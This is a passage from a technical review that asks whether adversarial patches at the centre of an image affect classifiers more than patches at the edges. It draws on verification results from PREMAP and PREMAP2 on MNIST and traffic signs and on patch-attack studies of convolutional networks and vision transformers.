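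To get a lower bound on the margin, the algorithm replaces A with its lower line, α(t − 0.3), and C with its upper line, 0.5 − 0.5t. The best slope is α = 1, which gives the bound 1.5t − 0.6. This bound is at least zero for t ≥ 0.4, so the first polytope is the interval from 0.4 to 1. The coverage ratio is therefore 0.6 divided by 2/3, or 0.9.

The run would end there with a target of 0.75, but with a higher target the algorithm would split on neuron C, which switches off at t = 0.625 and so divides the interval most evenly. Below 0.625, C is exactly 0.5 − 0.8t, and the bound becomes 1.8t − 0.6, which proves the prediction correct from t = 1/3 upwards. Above 0.625, C is zero and the bound is t − 0.1, which is positive throughout. Together, the two polytopes cover the whole preimage.

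### Polytopes as an indirect sign of instability

Every split replaces one polytope with two and makes an unstable neuron stable in that part of the region. If the region had no unstable neurons, the first bounds would be exact and one polytope would be enough. A large number of polytopes therefore indicates unstable neurons, and Björklund and colleagues note that the maximum number of splits depends on how many unstable neurons there are.

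The reverse doesn't hold, since the central patch in the five-pixel example makes three neurons unstable, yet one polytope already reaches a coverage ratio of 0.9. The number of polytopes needed depends on whether the relaxation errors are large compared with the margin. If a patch hides part of a digit, the margin may shrink for most fillings, and the algorithm would then need more polytopes even if the errors and the number of unstable neurons stayed the same.

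The number of polytopes also depends on how the algorithm splits. Instead of fixing the state of a neuron, it can halve the range of an input value, which can stabilise several neurons at once. In a *PREMAP* task where a network steers an aircraft into formation, input splitting took 2 polytopes and neuron splitting took 226. Zhang and colleagues used neuron splitting for MNIST because input splitting had performed less well in preliminary experiments.

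### The MNIST results

The network has six layers of 100 neurons and comes from VNN-COMP 2022, a competition for neural network verifiers. It has no convolutional layers, so a central patch cannot benefit from overlapping more convolution windows than a corner patch. Any difference between the positions must come from the learned weights and the image around the patch.

*PREMAP* reports most of these experiments twice, without and with an improvement called Lagrangian optimisation. In the original algorithm, splitting on a neuron makes only that neuron's relaxation exact. The improved version also uses the sign of the neuron's pre-activation z in each part of the split. For any β ≥ 0, it can add βz to a lower bound in the part where z ≤ 0, or subtract βz in the part where z ≥ 0, because neither change raises the bound. The extra term changes the coefficients that the backward pass carries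 to earlier layers, and a good choice of β reduces the relaxation error there.

In the table, the 6 × 6 result comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from *PREMAP*. An asterisk marks a run that ended below the target of 0.75.

| Perturbation | Polytopes, original | Coverage ratio, original | Polytopes, Lagrangian | Coverage ratio, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.06 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
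| L-infinity, ε = 0.07 | 247 | 0.752 | 40 | 0.756 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.08 | 522 | 0.751 | 290 | 0.751 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.09 | 733 | 0.165* | 563 | 0.751 |
| 3 × 3 patch, centre | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 678 | 0.382* | 678 | 0.427* |
| 6 × 6 patch, corner | 2 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 0.842 | 7 | 0.861 |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 956 | 0.033* | 954 | 0.214* |

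One polytope covered the whole preimage for a 3 × 3 patch at the centre, but 678 polytopes covered less than 40% of the preimage for a 4 × 4 patch there. In the corner, seven polytopes were enough for a 7 × 7 patch, which has about three times as many pixels as the 4 × 4 patch.

No patch size was tested at both positions, but this is not a serious gap. A 4 × 4 corner patch fits inside the 7 × 7 one, so it cannot make any additional first-layer neurons unstable. It would almost certainly have been at least as easy for the algorithm as the 7 × 7 patch, and a same-size comparison would then have favoured the corner even more.

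Lagrangian optimisation helped a great deal with L-infinity perturbations but much less with patches. At ε = 0.09, the original algorithm stopped at a coverage ratio of 0.165, while the improved version reached the target with fewer polytopes. A failure to reach the target can therefore result from the algorithm's limits as well as the network's behaviour. Neither version reached the target for the 4 × 4 central patch or the 8 × 7 corner patch.

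If the gradient were spread evenly, the 7 × 7 corner patch would match an ε of about 0.06, and the 4 × 4 central patch would match about 0.02. The corner patch came close to this prediction, since its count of seven polytopes lies between those for ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.07. The central patch was much harder than predicted. With the original algorithm, its coverage ratio lies between those for ε = 0.08 and ε = 0.09, as if the pixels under it had about four times the average gradient.

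This matching is crude, though. An 8 × 7 patch should resemble an ε of about 0.07, but in the corner it gave a lower coverage ratio than ε = 0.09, so the network evidently does not ignore its input there.

### From a rise at the centre to a rise at both positions

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues observed that the number of polytopes increased sharply with patch size for central patches but not for corner patches. This led to their hypothesis about central pixels and unstable neurons. Their largest corner patch was 7 × 7.

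*PREMAP* included an 8 × 7 corner patch and found a sharp increase there too. Seven extra pixels raised the number of polytopes from 7 to 956 and lowered the coverage ratio from 0.842 to 0.033. The step from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4 at the centre also adds seven pixels. *PREMAP* therefore keeps the same proposed explanation but makes a weaker observation, that the count rises sharply at both positions but the algorithm can handle larger patches in the corner before this happens.

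For this image and network, the original algorithm began to fail at a patch size between 9 and 16 pixels in the centre and between 49 and 56 pixels in the corner. A corner patch could therefore be about three to six times as large as a central one before the algorithm began to fail.

The later paper, *PREMAP*, adds new settings but does not independently replicate the earlier result. It evidently reprints the earlier run for the 4 × 4 patch and the original algorithm, since both papers report 678 polytopes, the same coverage ratio and a running time of 455.988 seconds.

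Part of the steepness probably comes from measuring volume in many dimensions. Suppose a linear bound gives each of the 16 pixels under a 4 × 4 patch a coefficient of the same size m. The bound's value can vary by 16m across all fillings, but for about 95% of random fillings it lies within a band 4.6m wide, because the effects of independent pixels largely average out. If relaxation error lowers the bound by 4.6m, the share of fillings for which it is positive can drop from about 98% to 2%.

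The band takes up a smaller share of the full range as the number of pixels grows, falling from 29% for 16 pixels to 15% for 56 and 4% for an L-infinity perturbation of all 784. A modest loosening of the bounds can therefore remove most of the coverage, even if the network's predictions hardly change. These percentages only illustrate the effect, because the nine real bounds have unequal coefficients.

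### Random fillings

*PREMAP* also computes over-approximations, which contain the whole preimage and possibly some misclassified images. The method is the same except that it bounds the margins from above. The coverage ratio is now at least 1, and the algorithm reduces it toward a target, usually 1.25.

For a 10 × 10 patch at the centre and a 16 × 15 patch in the corner, the entire perturbation region already met that target as an over-approximation, so the algorithm did not need to refine it. *PREMAP* mentions this only to explain why it used stricter targets for these two patches, but the result also shows how often random fillings change the prediction.

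If the volume of the region is at most 1.25 times the volume of the preimage, the preimage fills at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of the region. At least 80% of random fillings therefore leave the predicted class unchanged. *PREMAP* does not state this conclusion, but it follows from the definition of the coverage ratio. Estimating this share only requires running the network on random fillings, so the estimate doesn't depend on unstable neurons or on the quality of the bounds.

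The same reasoning gives upper limits. For an 11 × 11 central patch and a 16 × 16 corner patch, the algorithm had to split the region to reach 1.25, so the ratio for the whole region must have been above 1.25. This means fewer than 80% of random fillings kept the class. The stricter targets give upper limits for the other two patches.

| Patch | Pixels | Target ratio | Polytopes | Random fillings that keep the class (inferred) |
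|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, centre | 100 | 1.10 | 387 | 80% to 91% |
| 11 × 11, centre | 121 | 1.25 | 317 | under 80% |
| 16 × 15, corner | 240 | 1.05 | 616 | 80% to 95% |
| 16 × 16, corner | 256 | 1.25 | 285 | under 80% |

With 10,000 samples, the sampling error in each share is below one percentage point. The share falls below 80% somewhere between 100 and 121 pixels at the centre, and between 240 and 256 pixels in the corner. By this measure, a corner patch has to be about 2 to 2.6 times as large as a central patch to have the same effect. This is good evidence that the central region has more influence on this network's predictions for this image, though the difference is smaller than in the under-approximation results.

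At these sizes, however, a corner patch also covers part of the centre. A 16 × 16 patch in the upper-left corner covers the first 16 rows and columns of a 28 × 28 image, which include all of a centred 4 × 4 patch. A 16 × 15 patch covers 12 of those 16 central pixels. Some of the damage attributed to the corner may therefore come from central pixels, in which case the true difference between the positions would be larger. A 16 × 16 patch also hides a third of the image, and filling it with noise might confuse the network wherever it was placed.

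Loose bounds are a much more plausible reason for the low coverage of the 4 × 4 central patch than frequent errors by the network. If the experiments used the same image, at least 80% of random fillings of a 10 × 10 patch in the same place kept the class, but the algorithm could prove only 38% of the preimage correct for the 4 × 4 patch. A result for a large patch does not strictly carry over to a smaller one, but random noise in 16 pixels seems unlikely to do more harm than random noise in 100. These results do not show whether an attacker could find a filling that fools the network.

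*PREMAP* cites the number of polytopes in the over-approximations as further evidence that central pixels are influential, on the grounds that smaller central patches needed more splits than corner patches. The numbers support this only weakly. With the same target of 1.25, the 11 × 11 central patch needed 317 polytopes and the 16 × 16 corner patch needed 285. In the other pair, the corner patch needed more (616 against 387), but its target was stricter, so the counts are not comparable.

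### One image and one network

All these results concern a single network and "a given MNIST image", as *PREMAP* describes it. The results do not include the image's digit or any variation between images. The same patch might have quite different effects on the empty middle of a 0 and the stroke through the middle of a 1. With only nine patch settings and no repetition across images, there is no way to tell how typical the difference between centre and corner is.

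*PREMAP* also describes the patch positions only as the centre and the upper-left corner, without pixel coordinates. A 3 × 3 or 11 × 11 patch must lie half a pixel off centre in an image 28 pixels wide. This shift probably matters less than testing only one of the four corners. Because MNIST digits lie near the middle of the image, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the central position from the effect of the digit.

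The runs for the 4 × 4 central patch and the 8 × 7 corner patch stopped before reaching the target, so their counts of 678 and 956 polytopes don't show how many each run would have needed. Each might have needed a few hundred more or many thousands more. The corner patch's much lower coverage ratio suggests that it was harder, but its higher polytope count does not.

It is also unclear how the iteration limit produced these polytope counts. *PREMAP* gives a limit of 1,000 iterations for its control tasks. If the same limit applied to MNIST and every split added a polytope to the count, all unfinished runs would end with 1,001 polytopes. They ended with 678, 733 and 956. The program may leave out empty polytopes, but *PREMAP* does not explain the difference.

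Zhang and colleagues offered unstable neurons as a hypothesis, and neither paper tabulates how many there were for any patch. *PREMAP* states in its discussion of Lagrangian optimisation that larger patches lead to a rapid increase in unstable neurons, but gives no figures.

The polytope counts don't show how many neurons were unstable for either patch. Ten unstable neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations of states, so runs with 678 and 956 polytopes both imply at least ten. Either count is compatible with almost any number from ten up to the network's total of about 600. A direct test would need little extra computation, because the algorithm already computes bounds on every neuron before its first split. Counting the unstable neurons for patches of equal size at both positions would show whether the centre causes more instability.

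## Does position matter on other images and networks?

Björklund and colleagues extended the comparison from one digit to many colour images, using their algorithm PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP. They published the paper in May 2025 and revised it that October. They ran PREMAP2 on three datasets: GTSRB (German traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

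The experiment used randomly chosen images from every class, each with a rectangular patch placed at random and ranging in size from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. PREMAP2 then had ten minutes to build an under-approximation with a coverage ratio of 0.9, compared with the less strict target of 0.75 in the MNIST experiments. The patches cover between 0.9% and 3.5% of a 32 × 32 image. Because each pixel has three colour values, the attacker controls between 27 and 108 numbers.

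### A better rule for choosing splits

Björklund and colleagues point out that PREMAP's rule of dividing the random samples evenly doesn't indicate how much the bounds will tighten. In the original version of their paper, they compared twelve rules, and this one was among the worst. One of the better rules multiplies a neuron's two bounds by each other and by the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound on the output. With a coefficient of 1, a neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 scores 1 (ignoring the sign), while one with bounds of −0.42 and 0.02 scores only 0.0084. PREMAP2 therefore wastes few splits on neurons that are barely unstable or that hardly affect the output.

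The new rules, together with tighter bounds and several shortcuts, raised the share of GTSRB runs that finished in time from 50% to 85% on the fully connected network and from 36% to 70% on the convolutional one. ProbSpec, a competing method that splits only on pixel values, finished 29% of runs on the fully connected network and 13% on the convolutional one.

The MNIST counts of 678 and 956 polytopes came from the older rule, so part of the sharp rise with patch size may reflect poor choices of neuron. Those choices are less likely to explain the difference between centre and corner, because the same rule applied to both.

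### Inner and outer patches

Björklund and colleagues classed a patch as inner if its centre was within 10 pixels of the centre of the image, and as outer otherwise. They then plotted the running times for each group, dataset and network.

On GTSRB and SVHN, the time depended strongly on the location of the patch, and inner patches were harder. Björklund and colleagues expected this because the signs and digits are in the middle of the images. They think the SVHN network relies even more on the centre because some images also show distracting digits around the one to be classified. They do not report a strong dependence for CIFAR-10, though there could be a moderate one. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes from datasets of centred signs and digits, including MNIST.

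The inner group is quite broad. If the 10 pixels are a straight-line distance, it contains 35% of all positions for a 3 × 3 patch and 43% for a 6 × 6 patch. Two 6 × 6 patches in the same row, centred 9 and 11 pixels from the middle, share two thirds of their pixels but belong to different groups. The outer group includes many patches that are far from any corner. Such a coarse division tends to make the difference between groups look smaller, so comparing patches at the centre with patches in the corners would probably show a larger one.

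Patch size introduces a small bias in the opposite direction. The centre of a large patch can't get as close to the edge of the image, so large patches are more often inner patches. If all patches were square and each size equally common, inner patches would average about 22 pixels and outer patches 21. This difference is probably too small to explain a strong dependence.

For GTSRB, the revised paper also gives averages over both groups:

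| Network | Approximation | Average coverage ratio | Finished in ten minutes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | under | 0.88 | 85% | 108.5 s |
| Convolutional | under | 0.71 | 70% | 203.8 s |
| Fully connected | over | 1.05 | 94% | 41.7 s |
| Convolutional | over | 1.12 | 94% | 39.0 s |

Most patches were either easy or far too hard for the time allowed, so the average times combine two very different kinds of run. On the fully connected network, the 15% of under-approximations that hit the limit account for about 90 of the 108.5 seconds, so the runs that finished must have taken only about 20 seconds on average. The same calculation gives about 35 seconds for the convolutional network.

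Many of the unfinished runs had proved very little. On the convolutional network, they must have averaged a coverage ratio of about 0.3 or less, because every finished run had reached at least 0.9. PREMAP2 typically starts slowly. When Björklund and colleagues plotted its progress on a stop sign with a sunbeam across it, it could prove nothing at first because the bounds were too loose. It then gained coverage, and slowed down again as the parts of the region became smaller. If PREMAP2 still has not proved anything about a patch after ten minutes, the patch gets a ratio of zero, however well the network classifies images with that patch.

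### Why convolutional networks take longer

For the 43 classes of GTSRB, the layer sizes imply that the convolutional network has about 47,000 parameters, compared with 1.1 million in the fully connected network. But the convolutional network has far more neurons, because it applies the same few weights at many places in the image. Its first layer applies 32 filters at 30 × 30 positions, which makes 28,800 activations, while the whole fully connected network has 900. Björklund and colleagues attribute the longer times to this difference, because more unstable neurons mean slower bound calculations and more possible splits.

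However, a small patch cannot make most of the 28,800 neurons unstable. Each filter is applied to windows of 3 × 3 pixels, so a 6 × 6 patch away from the edge overlaps 8 × 8 = 64 window positions. With 32 filters, the patch can influence 2,048 first-layer neurons, about 7% of the total. This is still nearly seven times the 300 neurons in the first layer of the fully connected network, all of which take input from the patch.

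The same 6 × 6 patch in a corner touches only 36 window positions and can influence 1,152 neurons. A 3 × 3 patch can influence 800 neurons when it is near the middle and 288 when it is in a corner. Some of the difference between inner and outer patches on convolutional networks could therefore come from the design of the first layer. Only patches within two pixels of the edge can influence fewer neurons, and these make up about 40% of the outer positions for a 4 × 4 patch.

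More neurons make the analysis slower but don't make the network easier to fool, as the over-approximations show. If the network assigns the same class for at least 91% of random fillings, the whole perturbation region already meets the target of 1.1 and needs no splitting. Björklund and colleagues found this especially often with the convolutional networks, which they describe as more robust.

Judging by the completion rates on GTSRB, about 89% of the over-approximations on the convolutional network needed no splitting, compared with 85% on the fully connected one. For under-approximations, the rates were about 8% on the convolutional network and 27% on the fully connected one. So the convolutional network kept its prediction at least as reliably under random fillings, but proving anything about it was much harder. These rates don't measure how well either network resists a deliberate attack.

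### A map of one speed-limit sign

Averages over many images cannot show which part of a picture makes a patch hard to analyse. Björklund and colleagues therefore took a single 50 km/h speed-limit sign, covered it with a grid of 4 × 4 patches, and ran PREMAP2 separately for each one. They mapped three quantities:

- the preimage volume, given as the share of fillings that keep the correct class
- the coverage ratio, which they call the "approximation ratio"
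- the number of iterations before PREMAP2 reached its target or ran out of time

On the volume map, an area near the digit 5 stands out slightly. In the original version of the paper, Björklund and colleagues concluded from this kind of map that the network was robust to patches of this size on this image. On the maps of coverage ratio and iterations, more of the area around the 5 stands out. The 5 is left of the middle of the sign, so the hardest positions here are not simply the most central ones.

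Björklund and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the other speed-limit signs, some of which differ only in the first digit. To tell these signs apart, the network has to react strongly to small details in that digit, which makes it highly nonlinear there. In the original version, they noted especially low coverage where two patches could turn the 5 into an 8. A single 4 × 4 patch can make only part of that change, which may be why random fillings rarely changed the prediction even where the analysis was hard.

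All three maps highlight the area around the 5, but the agreement between coverage ratio and iterations is little extra evidence. Both are measured in the same run, and a run that hits the time limit has a low ratio and usually many iterations. The volume map is a more independent check, but it supports the finding in only a small part of that area.

In the rest of that area, PREMAP2 performed poorly even though random fillings almost never changed the prediction. The network may be safe there and the bounds loose, or a few fillings may change the prediction. Random samples can easily miss such fillings, but a deliberate attack at each grid position could settle some of these cases.

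Björklund and colleagues still use difficulty as a secondary sign of importance when the volume map is blank. In about a fifth of cases in a later test with composite images, they found no patch that changed the prediction, so they ranked the positions by running time instead.

### Giving less weight to unrealistic brightness

The maps so far treat all fillings as equally likely, including ones a camera would hardly ever record. For example, a real sticker in a dark photograph would be dark too. Björklund and colleagues kept the full range from black to white and gave each filling a weight. They did not cap the patch's brightness because a proof for the smaller region would not have covered patches with reflectors or lamps.

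Let m be the brightness of the brightest pixel in the original image, and p the brightness of a pixel in the patch, averaged over its three colours. The pixel contributes the factor

1 − max(0, p − m)/(1 − m),

and the weight of the filling is the product of these factors over the patch. With m = 0.4, any pixel up to 0.4 contributes 1, a pixel at 0.7 contributes 0.5, and a white pixel contributes 0. A 4 × 4 patch with every pixel at 0.7 therefore has a weight of 1 in 65,536, while a patch with no pixel above 0.4 has the full weight of 1.

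Weights this uneven can make an estimate depend on only a handful of samples. Björklund and colleagues checked for this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For every patch, it was at least 30% of the actual number of samples.

Björklund and colleagues then mapped the time PREMAP2 needed to reach its target on a dark traffic-sign image, extrapolating for runs that exceeded the time limit. Patches outside the sign stood out less on the map even without weights, and less still with them. They infer that a patch outside the sign needs a greater change to affect the prediction, which matches their comparison of inner and outer patches.

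The inference is plausible but indirect, because the map records running time, not changed predictions. The weights change how much each part of the perturbation region counts towards the target, but not the region itself, so the initial bounds and the number of unstable neurons stay the same. Two runs with identical unstable neurons can therefore take different amounts of time, which is another reason not to use running time as a substitute for counting unstable neurons.

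### The missing count

Björklund and colleagues use unstable neurons to explain why convolutional networks are slow to analyze, but they don't report how many neurons are unstable for inner or outer patches. Their results support part of Zhang and colleagues' proposal, since patch position clearly affects how difficult the analysis is on traffic signs and house numbers. Central patches may be harder because they make more neurons unstable, but larger relaxation errors or smaller margins could also slow the algorithm.

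The running times also don't show at what size a patch becomes hard at each position, as the MNIST experiments do. Testing this on GTSRB would require several patch sizes at each position and many images. PREMAP2's code is public, so other researchers could run such a test and also record the number of unstable neurons.

No work from 2026 appears to report these counts. The closest is *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, which measures how many neurons remain stable across a set of 2 × 2 patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This joint stability was usually lower in earlier layers than in later ones, though some CIFAR-10 networks showed the reverse. A neuron isn't counted if any patch in the set makes it unstable, so we can't tell from this measure whether central or edge patches were responsible.

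Nakagawa and colleagues instead search for the worst patch contents and the worst location together. An exact solution would identify where an attacker could do the most damage on a given image, but it would not give the number of unstable neurons at each location.

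## Do actual patch attacks succeed more often at the centre?

Patch attacks succeed more often at the centre in some experiments, most clearly on ordinary convolutional networks that classify photographs. But corner patches also succeed often, and position seems to make little difference on vision transformers. The effect of position depends largely on whether the attacker designs the patch for the tested position or pastes in a ready-made one.

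### Early patches away from the object

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a sticker that made a classifier label a photograph of a banana as a toaster. They trained the patch on many photographs, moving, scaling and rotating it at random, so that it would work on new images in any position. They also tested it at random positions, on 400 images for each size, so their success rates average over positions and don't let us compare the centre with the corners.

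In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) put a 42 × 42 patch, about 2% of a 299 × 299 photograph, near the corners to avoid the main object. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They first computed a separate patch for each combination of image, position and target class. The network predicted the target class in 91% of cases and some wrong class in 98%. However, these patches could contain pixel values outside the range from black to white, which no real image can have.

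Karmon and colleagues computed one small patch with valid pixel values for each of 14 target classes. They placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, where it usually misses the main object. The network still stopped predicting the original class in 78.9% of cases and predicted the target class in 74.1%.

*LaVAN* also reports a test in which patches were moved across the test images two pixels at a time. On average, a patch displaced the original class at 97% of positions, so the success rate at the centre could be at most three percentage points above the average. But this test used patches with unrestricted values, and *LaVAN* reports no equivalent for patches with valid values.

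### PatchMap

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, ran a much larger sweep with valid pixel values. Their dataset, PatchMap, records how ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classifies ImageNet photographs with a patch at each position on a grid. The images are 224 × 224 pixels, and the grid is 112 × 112, which gives 12,544 positions spaced two pixels apart. The patches come from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a collection of ten universal patches optimised on several networks at once. Each patch pushes the prediction toward a particular class, such as a plate or an electric guitar.

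The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a sweep of two patches at three sizes over 2,000 images, or about 150 million predictions. The first version describes a sweep of all ten patches over 50,000 images, but the journal version covers all ten only in a preliminary test on 50 images. Kimhi and colleagues chose the plate and guitar patches for the full sweep because they had the highest success in that test, so the results describe unusually effective patches.

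The table shows the share of images for which at least one patch position changed the prediction. It also shows the average drop in the correct class's probability at the position where that drop was largest.

| Patch size | Share of the image | Success at best position, plate | Success at best position, guitar | Fall in confidence, plate | Fall in confidence, guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.98% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
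| 25 × 25 | 1.25% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.20% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Reducing the area by a factor of 25 lowers the success rate by only 15 to 23 percentage points. (Both versions say that a 10 × 10 patch covers barely 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.)

These rates are for an attacker who can try thousands of positions on each image and keep the best. A 10 × 10 patch fits entirely inside the image at 11,664 positions on such a grid. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the prediction at each position, independently of the others, it would succeed at one or more positions on 69% of images. Real positions are not independent, because neighbouring patches nearly coincide, but a high success rate at the best position is still weak evidence of a high success rate at a typical one.

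It is also unclear how many images the top row is based on. Its figures of 0.84 and 0.94 are identical to those for the same patches in the preliminary test, so they may come from 50 images instead of 2,000. With 50 images, the sampling error would be about three to five percentage points.

A map of the average success rate at each position would show most directly whether patch attacks succeed more often at the centre. Kimhi and colleagues define such a map in their evaluation protocol but don't report it in either version of their paper. They have released the data, so other researchers could compute it.

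### Random, fixed and object-guided placement

Kimhi and colleagues also compared three ways to choose a position without querying the classifier. Random placement draws the position uniformly. Fixed placement uses the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image. Object-guided placement relies on a segmentation network, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or to the background, and puts the patch where it covers the most object. These are the attack success rates for the 50 × 50 plate patch in the first version:

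| Model | Random | Fixed | Object-guided | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 points |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 points |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% | 6 points |

Object-guided placement worked best for every model, patch and size, but the gains were modest. Kimhi and colleagues report an average gain over random placement of 8 points on the four ordinarily trained models, but the average from their table is 6.5. The journal version changes the EfficientNet-B1 row, which lowers the average to 6.0, although the text still has 8. For 25 × 25 patches, the gain was mostly between two and four points.

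Fixed placement did worse than random placement in 30 of the 31 comparisons in the journal version. This doesn't show whether patches work better at the centre, because neither version gives the lengths of the four offsets. If the offsets were short, the result would be evidence against an advantage for the centre, but if they were long, the fixed patches would lie near the edge and the result would be evidence for one.

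The most effective positions were mostly on the object, but large parts of the object were not especially vulnerable. Kimhi and colleagues say in the published peer-review record that the vulnerable spots tend to be heads, logos and other distinctive parts. They also acknowledge that their method can choose the wrong place when a photograph contains several objects.

### Hiding the object or adding misleading content

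A patch placed on an object hides part of it and also adds content designed to mislead the network. An experimenter could separate these effects by putting a plain square of the same size at the same positions. PatchMap has no such control, so the gain from object-guided placement might come largely from hiding the object.

The missing control matters most for the smallest patches. At random positions, a 10 × 10 plate patch changed ResNet-18's prediction on 18% of images, a surprisingly high rate for a ready-made patch covering 0.2% of the image. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) applied severe natural corruptions to 16% of the image and changed only 6.8% of a ResNet18's predictions. The two networks were trained differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

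Gu and colleagues also optimised one 16 × 16 patch, covering 0.5% of the image, which changed 39.4% of the same network's predictions. Misleading content in one small square thus did far more harm than corruption spread over 32 squares of that size. This is not a perfect test of hiding, because a corrupted square may still show some of the object. Brown and colleagues used a different control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, and found it much less effective than their adversarial toaster patch.

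Two experiments from October 2026 compared optimised patches with random or blank ones, on models that control a robot from camera images. *TAPDreamer* (2026) found that an optimised patch covering 3.96% of the image cut the robot's task success to 3.85%, while a random patch of the same size left it at 89.25%, so hiding part of the view evidently did little harm. Size mattered a great deal, since an optimised patch covering 3.35% of the image left task success at 65.60%.

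Hiding part of the image did much more damage in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026). A blank patch lowered the average task success rate of OpenVLA, another robot-control model, from 68.75% to 48.15%, and a random patch had almost the same effect. The strongest optimised patch lowered it to 33.2%, so a blank patch accounts for nearly 60% of that fall. The attackers computed the optimised patch on a related model, and they might have found a more harmful one with direct access to OpenVLA.

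### Moving a patch or optimising a new one

An optimised patch can fail in a new position even though another patch would succeed there. *TAPDreamer* tested patches optimised separately for each of the four corners of the camera view, and all of them reduced task success to zero. Copying the upper-left patch to the other three corners left task success between 93.5% and 95%. Karmon and colleagues also found that when a patch was made for one image and position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the original prediction.

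Maps made with a fixed patch, such as PatchMap's, show where that patch works, which may not be where the network is most vulnerable. Training a patch at many positions reduces this problem. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that patches generally worked best when the test positions followed the same rule as the training positions. Placing patches on the regions most important to the network brought a slight gain that was not statistically significant.

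In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), Rao, Stutz and Schiele optimised a patch's content and position together. After each update to the patch's pixels, their attack tries moving the patch by two pixels and keeps the move that most increases the network's loss, a measure of its error. They tested 8 × 8 patches on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. To avoid covering essential features, they never let a patch overlap the central 10 × 10 pixels. The experiment therefore shows how vulnerable the networks are to patches outside that area, but can't compare the centre with the rest of the image.

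On GTSRB, an ordinary network misclassified 12.5% of images with a patch at a fixed place near the upper-left corner, 95.4% with patches at random places outside the centre, and 98.8% with full position search. The comparison is uneven because Rao and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if any of 33 attempts succeeded, and the random attack could use a different position each time. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance, at least one of the 33 would succeed on about 95% of images. The fixed patch caused errors on roughly 10% of images, after subtracting the errors the network made without a patch. Some images are easier to attack than others, so the average chance at a random position was probably above 9%, but the gap between positions could still be far smaller than the gap between 12.5% and 95.4%.

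On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network misclassified between 99.9% and 100% of images under each of these attacks, so we can't use the success rates to rank patch positions. Detecting any difference between positions would require a smaller patch or a weaker attack.

Training on patches at one position gave little protection elsewhere. A GTSRB network trained against a patch in a fixed position misclassified 3.0% of images with a patch there, but 85.6% of images with patches at random positions. Training with a position search reduced the error against the strongest attack to about 10.5%.

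### Convolutional networks and transformers

The best evidence for an advantage at the centre comes from Gu and colleagues. They divided ImageNet photographs into a 14 × 14 grid and measured how often patches optimised at each of the 196 positions succeeded. On ResNet18, patches succeeded most often around the centre. On DeiT-tiny, a vision transformer of similar size that they trained in the same way, the success rate was about the same everywhere. Two larger networks, ResNet50 and DeiT-small, differed in a similar way.

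A vision transformer cuts an image into squares called tokens and uses attention to weight how much each token contributes to the others. Gu and colleagues found that an adversarial patch can attract this attention even when the object is elsewhere. That would explain why placing the patch at the edge protects the model so little. It also fits the overall success rates for a single patch, 63.3% on DeiT-tiny, a vision transformer, and 39.4% on ResNet18, a convolutional network.

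Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, also optimised patches across the whole image and mapped the resulting loss for individual photographs. In networks adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, the loss was highest where the patch covered distinctive features of the object. Ordinary networks, including a ResNet-50, showed no such pattern. This may be consistent with Gu and colleagues' result, because a tendency toward the centre can be clear in an average over many images but hard to see in a single image. The two ResNet-50 networks were also trained differently.

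On transformers, a patch's alignment with the token grid can also matter. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that patches made to cover exactly one token succeed much less often when they are out of line with the grid. Croce and Hein instead optimised new patches centred on the corners where four tokens meet. These produced a lower loss on the transformer DeiT-S than aligned patches, but an attacker who could choose among the positions still reduced the model's accuracy to 0% with either kind.

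Croce and Hein also showed that a weak attack can make a position look safe. An earlier study had found that DeiT-B, a larger transformer, kept 13.1% accuracy with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0% with the same patch size and position by using a better optimisation method.

Direct comparisons on other tasks give mixed results for the centre:

- In *CAAP* (2026), patches at the centre of palmprint images had the highest success on all three recognition networks, ahead of positions chosen by an attention map. Random and top-left positions did much worse.
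- On German traffic signs, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found that the best positions were those marked as important by Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions support a prediction. Central patches had mixed success and often did worse. Larger patches were more effective.
- *OmniPatch* (2026) attacked networks that label every pixel of a scene. Patches on sensitive regions did more damage than patches at the centre or at random positions, and damage increased with patch size.

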